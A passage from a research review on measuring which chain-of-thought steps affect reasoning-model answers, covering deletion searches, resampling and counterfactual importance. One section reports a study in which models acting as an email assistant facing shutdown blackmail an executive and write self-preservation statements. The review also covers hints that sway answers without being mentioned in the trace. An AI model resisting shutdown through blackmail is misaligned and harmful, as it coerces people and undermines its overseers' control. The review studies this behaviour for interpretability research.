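If sufficiency were the only condition, a single sentence stating the answer would qualify, even though the model would hardly ever write that sentence straight after a hard question. The attainability condition excludes such cases, but the researchers had already removed sentences that state the answer, so the condition mainly limits how disjointed the remaining text can become. On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 produced cores of similar size, while 0.99 produced larger ones because the search had to keep steps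 just to make the text sound natural. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, a long and otherwise ordinary text can pass even if it contains one very improbable jump.

### Three orders of deletion

The result of a greedy search can depend on which steps it tries to delete first, so Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders.

The first uses gradients, which measure how much the probabilities of the words in a later step would change if the model's numerical representation of an earlier step changed slightly. The search works backwards from the last step of the prefix, and for each step it includes, it adds the earlier steps that account for a chosen share of the total influence on that step. The share starts at 10 per cent and is raised until the selected steps meet both conditions. This resembles Brameier's data-flow trace, but it needs a cut-off because every sentence has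 some influence on later ones, while an instruction either reads a register or doesn't.

In a second stage, the search tries to delete the selected steps one by one, starting with those that have the least average influence on later steps. If a deletion fails, the step is restored to the trace and moved to the end of the queue. The search stops when it has retried every step in the queue since the last successful deletion and none could be deleted. Unlike Brameier's single pass, it retries steps that a later deletion may have made unnecessary. It never tries to delete the last step of the prefix.

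The second order comes from a language model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the trace and first identifies the steps that don't contribute to the answer, then ranks the others by importance. The third order is random. It has no first stage, so the search tries every step individually, which takes considerably longer.

The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix, not of the whole trace.

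| Model | HARP: gradient | HARP: random | HARP: judge | MATH-500: gradient | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

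Even after the cut at the sufficient prefix, the model could do without roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the steps. The gradient order gave the smallest cores in nine of the ten cases, but they were only about 2 to 4 percentage points smaller than those from the random order. The exception, Olmo on HARP, may not be real, because an appendix gives 20.1 per cent instead of 26.3 for what appears to be the same quantity.

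The judge's cores were 5 to 12 points larger than those from the random order. Random order is a stronger baseline than it sounds because each deletion still has to pass the test, so the order only affects which core the search ends up with.

The judge's instructions may explain part of its poor result. They describe restatements as safe to remove. In the example above, step 3 restates the first two steps, so a judge following these instructions would delete it first. The search would then have to keep steps 1 and 2. If it had started with step 1 or 2 instead, it could have deleted both and kept only step 3. The shortcut rule would have removed step 3, since it suffices on its own, but it would not remove a summary that covers only part of a problem.

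The judge also rejects a whole group of steps in the first stage, and the search never restores them, whereas the random search tests each deletion before making it. A larger core therefore doesn't prove that the judge got the reasoning wrong, because it may have selected steps that are logically important but that the model can answer without.

### Predicting which steps the search will keep

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to predict from a model's activations at each step whether the search had labelled that step important or removable. Important steps were those in the core, and removable steps were those the gradient method had dropped in its first stage. The examples were split evenly between the two, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probes were right at least 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini reached at most 60 per cent. The probes could make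 these predictions before the model wrote the later steps, because its activations at a step cannot depend on text it has not yet written.

The labels came from gradients, which also depend on the model's internal workings, so the probes might have learned only to reproduce the gradient ranking. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels obtained by deleting steps in random order, and accuracy was still 75 to 83 per cent. With randomly assigned labels, it fell to 50 per cent, as expected. The probes must have learned something about which steps the search can delete.

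The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated. They exclude the steps that the search deleted in its second stage, which are probably the hardest to classify. Each is also the best result on the evaluation data from any point in training, and picking the best result tends to favour lucky fluctuations.

The researchers conclude that a model's activations contain information about a step's importance that isn't in the text, but their comparison with Gemini is weak evidence for this. The probes were trained on many labelled steps, while Gemini had no examples. Gemini was also asked whether every later sentence would keep its logical basis, a stricter requirement than preserving the answer. Deleting step 1 of the example leaves the 84 in step 3 unexplained, but the model can still add the two numbers.

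However, in another of their experiments, a probe trained on a different model's activations as it read the same trace predicted the labels about as well. The second model had access only to the text, so the text must contain most of the relevant information, even if it takes a strong model to extract it. Simple features such as a step's length or position predicted much less. On HARP, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the model processed a step without the question and the earlier steps.

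### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Another approach lets the model rewrite the rest of the trace after each change. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts three probabilities from Pearl's work on causation. S is the original trace, and S′ is a version in which a faulty step replaces step sₜ and the model rewrites everything after it.

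- The probability of sufficiency applies to cases in which a different trace, or none, led to a wrong answer. It is the chance that S would have led to the right one.
- The probability of necessity applies to cases in which S led to the right answer. It is the chance that S′ would have led to a wrong one.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that S leads to the right answer and S′ to a wrong one.

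The difficulty is that PNS concerns two outcomes of the same run, and nobody can observe both. Yu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that S always leads to the right answer. The only remaining uncertainty is then what S′ would do, so

PNS = 1 − P(right answer | S′).

In the invented example at the start of the report, the model answered correctly in 92 of 100 rollouts without the sentence "12 times 7 is 84". If the alternatives in those rollouts count as faulty replacements, the PNS is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, which equals the sentence's total effect.

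The procedure for estimating PNS first checks that the full trace gives the right answer. For each step, it generates several alternative continuations and uses a model to score them. It then subtracts the average score from 1 and drops the step if the difference doesn't exceed a chosen threshold. It tests steps from the beginning of the trace to the end, so earlier deletions affect the tests of later steps.

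The estimate departs from the definition in two ways. First, the definition requires a faulty replacement, but the procedure requires only that the replacement have a different meaning, so it may be correct. The two kinds of replacement can give different results, because a false statement can cause a model to make errors even if the original step was unnecessary. Second, the scoring model also rates whether a continuation is coherent and logical, so a clumsy continuation that reaches the right answer can make the original step look necessary.

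The table shows how much the procedure shortened traces when a second model generated the alternatives. QwQ-32B-Preview or DeepSeek-R1 had written the original traces.

| Problems | QwQ: steps | QwQ: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: steps | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.9 → 3.0 | 93.3% → 97.9% | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 17.8 → 7.4 | 83.2% → 88.0% | 7.6 → 3.1 | 87.1% → 94.9% |
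| MATH-500 | 50.3 → 11.0 | 87.6% → 94.3% | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

The procedure removed more than half the steps in every case except QwQ's AIME traces, which lost 29 per cent. When Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, wrote both the traces and the alternatives, its AIME traces shrank only from 12.5 to 12.3 steps.

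Deleting idle steps can't explain the higher accuracy. The published algorithm uses the correct answer to find traces that are already right and shortens only those, so it should not increase the number of right answers. These figures therefore don't show that a model would do better on new problems if it wrote less.

A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Yu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 shortened traces, then gave them test problems. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-1.5B's traces fell from 77 to 33 steps, while its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.2 per cent. Training it on the unshortened versions of the same traces gave 55 steps and 81.6 per cent accuracy. For the other two models, training on the shortened traces gave the better accuracy on MATH-500. The experiment shows that models can learn to write less with little or no loss of accuracy, but a model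 that has learned to solve problems in fewer steps may still have needed the longer trace before training.

### Following a single path back from the answer

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) find the steps that matter most with a method that needs much less computation. They study small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text, and want to know whether the text supports the important steps of the trace.

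Their method masks sentences and measures how the perplexity of later text changes.

1. Start from the answer and find the sentence in the trace whose removal raises the answer's perplexity most.
2. Find the earlier sentence whose removal raises the perplexity of that sentence most.
3. Repeat this until the path reaches the supplied text.

This method also resembles Brameier's upward trace, but it follows only the strongest link at each point. In the example, step 3 depends on both earlier steps, but the method would follow only one of them, so the path may lack steps needed to produce the answer. Because the method masks one sentence at a time, it can also overlook a sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the trace.

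When R1-Distill-1.5B answered questions about news articles, the article supported every sentence in only 6 per cent of the traces. When Nie and colleagues checked only the sentences on the path, the figure rose to 39 per cent. Some of this increase is automatic, because fewer sentences give fewer chances for an unsupported one. If each sentence had a 10 per cent chance of being unsupported, a 20-sentence trace would have no unsupported sentences 12 per cent of the time, and a three-sentence path 73 per cent. A fair comparison would use randomly chosen sets of the same size. Most of the paths still contained at least one unsupported sentence, so the errors were not confined to the parts of the trace that mattered least.

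### More than one core

Besides searching for cores, Nikankin and colleagues altered single steps and left the rest of the trace in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, had another model paraphrase it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change did not meaningfully affect sufficiency. They also measured how much each change altered the model's activations at later steps, but found no clear way to group steps by function.

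These results can be consistent with cores that contain about a quarter of the prefix. If adding steps never spoils an answer, a leave-one-out test detects only the steps that belong to every core. In the example, the two cores have no step in common, so the test detects nothing. When a trace has several cores, the answer can therefore require many steps without depending on any particular one. The researchers also attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, but an answer stated elsewhere in the trace would produce the same result.

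Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, also note that a trace can have more than one smallest core. Their greedy search deletes the step whose removal is estimated to do the least harm, then re-estimates the harm for the remaining steps. Across six sets of problems, it removed 46 per cent of the steps on average, and the remaining core gave the original answer in 86 per cent of cases. Since the search accepts a deletion only if the answer stays the same, one would expect 100 per cent. Random variation may explain part of the gap, since a deletion that passed once can fail when the model answers again.

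Their cores may also be far from the smallest possible. For R1-Distill-7B on GSM8K, they contained 4.4 of 8.9 steps. Zhai and colleagues found that the first 1.5 of 5.5 steps were enough on average for the same model, and the smallest core can't be larger than this because those first steps already give the answer. The difference may come from how each study divides and tests the traces. Chowdhury and Manocha also define a stricter form of sufficiency, which requires the remaining steps to preserve the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. A core that meets this condition can be larger than one that preserves only the answer.

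When Chowdhury and Manocha gave the cores to models from other families, the answer stayed the same about 85 per cent of the time, so a core's effect does not depend only on the model that wrote the trace. Nikankin and colleagues could use probes to predict much of the choice of steps even with random deletion, so that choice cannot be entirely arbitrary. Neither result shows that two searches of the same trace would keep the same steps, and comparing the sizes of the cores cannot show this either.

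Repeating the search in different random orders shows how much the result depends on the order. Helmuth and colleagues simplified each evolved program 100 times for a similar reason. In the example, a search that tries removing step 1 or 2 first always ends with step 3 alone, and one that tries removing step 3 first always keeps steps 1 and 2. A single search would therefore label step 3 either as the only important step or as the only removable one. Over many random orders, step 3 would survive about two thirds of the time, and steps 1 and 2 about one third.

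## What changes when the rest of the trace is regenerated?

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, because the model rewrites everything after the cut. Of the tests on traces, it is therefore the closest to re-running a program after deleting an instruction. Unlike a program, however, the model can write the deleted part again, either immediately or much later. The measured effect can change severalfold depending on how researchers count the rollouts in which this happens.

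### Comparing rollouts with and without a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to single sentences. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition mathematics problems that this model solves in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. For each problem, they took one trace that reached the right answer and one that did not, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the answers from 100 rollouts that start just after it with those from 100 that start just before it and so begin with a replacement sentence.

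The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as the rollouts that start before the next, so each position needs only one set. The analysis covers only the part of each trace before the model settled on an answer, defined as the point after which more than 98 per cent of rollouts agree.

They measure the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the share of rollouts with the sentence that end in answer a, and p′(a) is the share without it, the divergence is

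D = Σ p′(a) × ln[p′(a) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero if the two sets have the same answers in the same proportions, and it grows as they move apart.

Bogdan and colleagues call the result resampling importance when every rollout in the second set counts. This measure can understate the importance of a sentence that the model tends to regenerate. For example, a model asked for 12 times 7 plus 6 will begin nearly every rollout with some version of "12 times 7 is 84", so the two sets hardly differ, however much the answer depends on that sentence.

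Counterfactual importance therefore counts only the rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning from the original sentence. The researchers measure this with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. Because 0.8 is the median similarity in their data, about half of all replacements count as different regardless of their content.

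Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts that include a given sentence reach the right answer. The model then generates 100 new rollouts starting from that sentence's position. Of these, 60 restate the sentence, and 54 of them are right. The other 40 begin with something different, and 20 of them are right. Accuracy drops by 16 points, to 74 per cent, over all 100 new rollouts, and by 40 points, to 50 per cent, over the 40 with a different replacement.

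Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prove how the two drops are related. If the model writes the same sentence again with probability π, then

drop against different replacements = drop against all replacements / (1 − π).

In the example, π is 0.6 and 16/0.4 is 40. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model almost always restates the sentence. If it does so in 98 of 100 rollouts, the formula divides by 0.02, which multiplies any sampling error by 50. Bogdan and colleagues give the same warning for sentences with fewer than about ten different replacements. They also write that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that the model almost always repeats, but according to the formula it underestimates them.

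Du and colleagues also object to the divergence itself. It doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and it can be large when the only change is from one irrelevant wrong answer to another. They instead use the signed change in the probability of a single outcome, such as the 16-point drop, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage.

### Plans and calculations

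*Thought Anchors* used a language model to sort the sentences in reasoning traces into eight types. On average, plans ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") and expressions of uncertainty, including those that return to an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, which make up more than half of all sentences. Statements of the final answer scored lowest. Repeating the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same problems produced a similar pattern.

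Forced answers produced a different ranking. When Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer 100 times, calculations changed the answers most. Resampled answers change earlier than forced ones, when the model starts on the approach that leads to a result rather than when the result first appears in the text. Once a plan is in the trace, the model will usually carry out the calculation in every rollout, so the calculation itself has little further effect on the resampled answers.

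One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. The share of rollouts with the right answer had been falling since sentence 6, but it rises sharply after sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because the only result in the trace is still 20.

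Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements that the model wrote for sentence 13, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", states the same plan in different words. Including it would make sentence 13 look less important than it was, so they count only replacements with a different meaning.

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects later sentences. Let F be the content of a later sentence. The effect of sentence sᵢ on F is

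P(F appears | sᵢ kept) − P(F appears | sᵢ replaced by something different).

A sentence can shape much of the later text even if it has little effect on the answer. In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points. Adding up all the 4s lowered the chance of a second check of the hundreds place by 22 points. Obtaining a difference of 89 raised the chances of six later doubts and checks by 16 to 28 points each.

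To measure direct effects between sentences, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time. Attention is how a model draws on earlier text. They left the later sentences as they were and measured how much the model's predictions for the words in them changed. The results correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures total effects, not just direct ones.

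*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between effects on everything a model might write and effects within one fixed trace. It studies only the fixed trace, partly because resampling takes much more compute. The basic method deletes each sentence once and calculates how probable the model finds the remaining sentences, without generating new text. For a trace of 144 sentences, this takes roughly one pass through the model per sentence, plus one for each part of the question. Resampling the whole trace would take 14,400 rollouts, each of which can be thousands of tokens long. The deletion method can explain why a sentence was likely given the rest of the text, but it can't show what the model would have written if part of that text had been missing.

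### How many sentences have almost no effect?

Bogdan and colleagues report averages for each type of sentence, but not the share of sentences that made no difference. Du and colleagues do report a share of this kind for small Qwen3 models. They chose 180 mathematics problems from six sets, had each model write ten responses per problem, split the responses into steps at blank lines, and sampled 50 rollouts after each step. They call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the response's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

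With thinking mode off, 1.8 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential on five sets of problems and 2.3 per cent on the sixth. The share was about 0.5 per cent with thinking mode on, which makes the model write a much longer trace.

Some of the other 98 to 99.5 per cent of steps also have an effect, but the test is too strict to count them. Two sets of 50 rollouts are too noisy to reveal a 10-point change, so the researchers assume that the probability stays level between sudden jumps and pool the rollouts on either side of each jump. They accept a jump only if it is at least 95 per cent likely to exceed 10 points and they can trace it to a single step. Of 17,310 detected jumps across all their models, 7,563 met these conditions, so including every detected jump would roughly double the share of steps counted. The method can also miss gradual changes because it looks for jumps.

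Long traces also have a low share of consequential steps for arithmetical reasons. If V₀ is the probability of the final answer before the first step and Vₙ is the probability after the last, the signed effects of all steps add up to

Vₙ − V₀.

If the probability rises from 50 to 100 per cent over 144 sentences, the average effect is about 0.35 percentage points per sentence. Much of the difference between the two modes may come from response length. The published counts give about 1.3 consequential steps per response with thinking mode off and 0.8 with it on, a much smaller gap than that between 1.8 and 0.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the thinking responses cover only three of the six sets of problems.

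A step can also be necessary and still have no total effect. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that must work out part of a logical expression before it can evaluate the whole. It does so in every rollout, so its chance of success is the same before and after that step. If a model always solves a problem when it writes a trace, every step has a total effect of zero, even if the model could not solve the problem without the trace.

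Du and colleagues also counted the responses in which the right answer was more likely than not after every step, starting with the first. For Qwen3-1.7B, turning on thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 per cent. A high probability at the start means only that the model will usually reach the right answer if it can keep writing. Du and colleagues interpret the increase as more problems being effectively solved before the response begins, but to show that the model already has the answer, one would have to force it to answer at that point.

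Du and colleagues' results by type of step partly agree with *Thought Anchors*. Among correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were often consequential with thinking mode on or off. With it on, calculations were also near the top, whereas *Thought Anchors* found them less important than plans and expressions of uncertainty. This is not a direct contradiction, because the two studies use different models and Du and colleagues count large effects instead of averaging all of them.

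Steps that affect the final answer are hard to identify just by reading the trace. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this sentence had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues trained language models to predict these effects from the text. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps that the models ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in responses with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 per cent in responses with correct answers. The predictions may be better for wrong responses because those often contain a consequential statement of the final answer, which is easy to recognise.

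### When the deleted idea comes back

Counterfactual importance checks only the first sentence of each new rollout for the deleted idea. If the model begins with something else but writes that idea ten sentences later, the rollout still counts as lacking it.

In the example above, 40 rollouts began with a different replacement. Suppose the model brings the content back later in 25 of these, and 19 of those 25 reach the right answer. Of the 15 where it never brings the content back, only one reaches the right answer. The measured effect depends on which rollouts are included.

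| Rollouts without the sentence | Number | Right answers | Drop from 90% | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 74% | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Different replacement | 40 | 50% | 40 points | 0.51 |
| Content never returns | 15 | 7% | 83 points | 1.91 |

Macar and colleagues use the condition in the last row for a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance. This measure is closer to deleting an instruction from a program, because a deleted instruction stays deleted for the rest of the run.

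However, keeping only the rollouts in which the content never returns can make an idle sentence look important. Suppose a trace about 12 times 7 plus 6 contains the sentence "The answer must be divisible by 6", which has no influence on the result. The model is right in 75 of 100 rollouts with the sentence and in 75 of 100 with it removed. But when it is removed, the model still mentions divisibility as a check after finding 90 in 70 of the 75 right rollouts, and in none of the wrong ones. The content therefore stays absent in 30 rollouts, of which only five are right, and accuracy appears to fall from 75 to 17 per cent. The filter keeps mostly failed rollouts because the model tends to bring the content back after it reaches the right answer.

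Macar and colleagues don't simply wait for rollouts without the content. Their procedure intervenes again each time the content returns.

1. Resample from the position of the deleted sentence.
2. In the new text, find the sentence most similar to the deleted one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, cut the text just before that sentence and resample from there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new text contains no similar sentence or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

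A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. A resilient sentence isn't necessarily important, because a model may keep repeating a fact from the question that doesn't affect its answer.

Repeated intervention removes the error in the divisibility example. The procedure cuts each of the 70 rollouts just before the check, after the model has found 90. The model then writes something else and still answers 90. Accuracy stays at 75 per cent, so the measured effect is zero, which is correct.

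Some selection remains in the published procedure for two reasons. First, rollouts in which the content still returns after the last permitted round fail the condition for the stricter measure and are dropped. Second, the procedure cuts before the most similar sentence instead of the first similar one. If the idea returns weakly in sentence 20 and more clearly in sentence 40, the cut comes before sentence 40 and sentence 20 stays. That rollout also fails the condition, even though further intervention could have corrected it. Always cutting at the first restatement, with no limit on rounds, would avoid both problems. Macar and colleagues do not discuss this selection or report how many rollouts they lose to it.

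### Statements about self-preservation

Macar and colleagues used these measures to study a scenario, adapted from earlier research at Anthropic, in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The model plays an assistant that handles a company's emails. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers wanted to know whether these sentences contribute to the decision.

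The experiment covered four reasoning models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama trained by Nvidia. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, sooner than any other type of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if there were only two outcomes, each with a chance of about 50 per cent. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to after-the-fact justifications than to causes of the decision.

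Selection is unlikely to explain such a small effect. The model probably accepts the shutdown more often in rollouts that never mention survival. This would make statements about survival look more important than they are, yet the measured effect was still close to zero.

The result for plans is more open to this objection. All types of sentence scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance, while plans scored higher on the stricter measure. But a typical plan in these traces is to threaten to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown. A rollout that ends in blackmail will almost always contain a similar sentence, so excluding rollouts with such sentences excludes nearly all the rollouts that end in blackmail.

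The finding also applies only to the written statements. Every rollout's prompt includes the emails about the shutdown, so a model could act to prevent the shutdown without mentioning survival in its trace. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

### Replacements the model would write itself

An edit to a trace is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences are usually off-policy. Researchers can make an on-policy edit by sampling many continuations from the model and keeping one with the desired meaning.

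Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences meant to discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model's traces, or came from other traces by the same model. Most of them changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar for insertions at the most influential positions and at random ones.

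They also checked the text right after each insertion. The table shows how often the model continued without responding to the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it responded to the sentence but kept its plan. The last two columns are from a separate experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: new plan |
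|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. But it changed its plan only about 3 to 5 percentage points more often after on-policy sentences, so immediate changes of plan don't explain the much larger difference in final behaviour. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often. The model ignored on-policy sentences more often than any other kind, although their average effect was slightly higher (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59).

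A model's probabilities for what comes next depend on the text of its trace, not on who wrote it, so any difference between on-policy and off-policy edits must come from the words. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere, while one of the resampled sentences, "However, that's speculative", refers to the specific idea just before it. The experiment therefore varies how specific the objections are as well as how plausible the text is. Separating the two would require off-policy sentences that are as specific as the resampled ones.

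The comparison matters for earlier tests because many of them use off-policy edits. Removing a step, inserting a mistake or suddenly demanding an answer often creates a trace that the model would not have produced. If the model ignores or repairs the edit, a step that affects the answer can look as if it doesn't. These results suggest that this error is more likely when a model is making a decision than when it is solving a mathematics problem, where it responded to most handwritten sentences.

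### Influence spread over many sentences

A trace can also determine the answer even when no single sentence has a noticeable effect. Macar and colleagues found signs of this when they gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the model gave the suggested wrong answer more often with the hint, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

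They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue, and recorded the answers from 100 rollouts. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30 per cent less often than unhinted ones, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

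Suppose the share of the suggested answer rises from 20 to 80 per cent over 60 sentences, or one percentage point per sentence. A test with 100 rollouts can't detect a one-point change, so every sentence would appear to have almost no effect, although together they determine the answer. Unlike in overdetermination, no single sentence is enough to produce the answer, and the influence becomes visible only when one adds or removes many sentences together.

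The increase alone does not show how much of this influence came from the hint. The researchers chose traces that ended in the suggested answer, and the final sentences of such a trace will usually lead any reader to that answer. An unhinted trace that happened to reach the same wrong answer would also show an increase, so comparing the two kinds of trace would show what the hint added. The gradual shape of the increase does show that the text's influence was spread across the trace, whatever caused the model to write it.

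Du and colleagues also tested a hint but left it in the prompt. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories from an internet forum whose readers had agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. When the prompt added that an expert thought otherwise, the share of answers siding with the narrator rose from 37 to 95 per cent, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. With the hint present, the answer was usually almost certain from the start, so the trace could add little.

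In the experiment by Macar and colleagues, text written under the influence of a hint did change the answer once the hint was removed. The models and questions differ, but the two results are consistent if either the hint or the trace alone can produce the answer. The same trace would then appear to influence the answer only when the hint is absent from the prompt.

Combining similar sentences from many traces makes small effects easier to detect. Macar and colleagues did this with traces in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each résumé and applicant name, sampled only one rollout from each sentence, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and calculated each group's average effect on the chance of an interview.

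Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability of an interview for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these sentences remind the model that it is not yet deciding whom to hire. However, "The candidate is John Smith", which gives no reason for or against an interview, was among the sentences with the strongest effects for five résumés, with effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points. An effect of about two points for a single résumé could therefore be due to chance or to the surrounding text.

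The experiment also shows that a sentence can strongly predict an answer while having little effect on it. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence had almost no total effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

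## Can a step help when its content does not matter?

Deleting a step from a trace removes more than its content. A step can contribute to the answer in three ways:

- Information. Later text draws on something in the step, such as the 84 in "12 times 7 is 84".
- Computation. The model performs calculations at every token position, and later positions can use the results even if the token itself is meaningless.
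- Connection. The step keeps the text in a form that the model can continue properly. A model that has learned to write a passage before its answer may do worse if there is no passage.

Whether a step's content matters is therefore a separate question from whether the step can be deleted. A row of dots has no content to use, but some models answer less accurately without it. If a trace contains the 84 twice, one can delete either sentence, but changing one of them to 94 may lead the model to a wrong answer, as altered numbers sometimes did in the experiment by Scalena and colleagues.

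The table shows what remains of each contribution after four kinds of edit.

| Edit to a step | Information | Positions for computation | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Paraphrase it | Kept | Roughly kept | Mostly kept |
| Replace it with filler of the same length | Lost | Kept | Usually lost |
| Replace it with a similar step from another problem | Replaced, perhaps by something misleading | Roughly kept | Mostly kept |

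Comparing two edits to the same step is more informative than making either one alone. If replacing the step with filler leaves the answer unchanged but deleting it changes the answer, the positions the step occupies probably matter. The step's information probably matters if the answer stays the same after a paraphrase but changes when a step from another problem is substituted.

### How empty positions can carry computation

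Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. At each token position, each layer calculates a list of numbers from the previous layer's results at that position and earlier ones. The last layer's result at the final position determines the next token. The number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token, but the model can perform many operations in parallel at different positions.

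Suppose some dots follow the question "What is 12 times 7 plus 9 times 8?" The model could calculate 84 at one dot and 72 at another, then retrieve both and add them at the position where the answer begins, without showing any of this work in the text.

But dots can't replace every kind of written step. When a model writes "84", a result from the last layer returns to the first layer as a new token, and the next calculation can use all the layers again. A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it carries no result back. Dots therefore allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that depend on one another.

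Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) state this limit formally in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Without intermediate text, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those solvable by circuits of moderate size whose depth does not grow with the input. A sufficiently long written trace can let it solve problems outside this class, but adding dots cannot, provided that their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

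### Training a model to use dots

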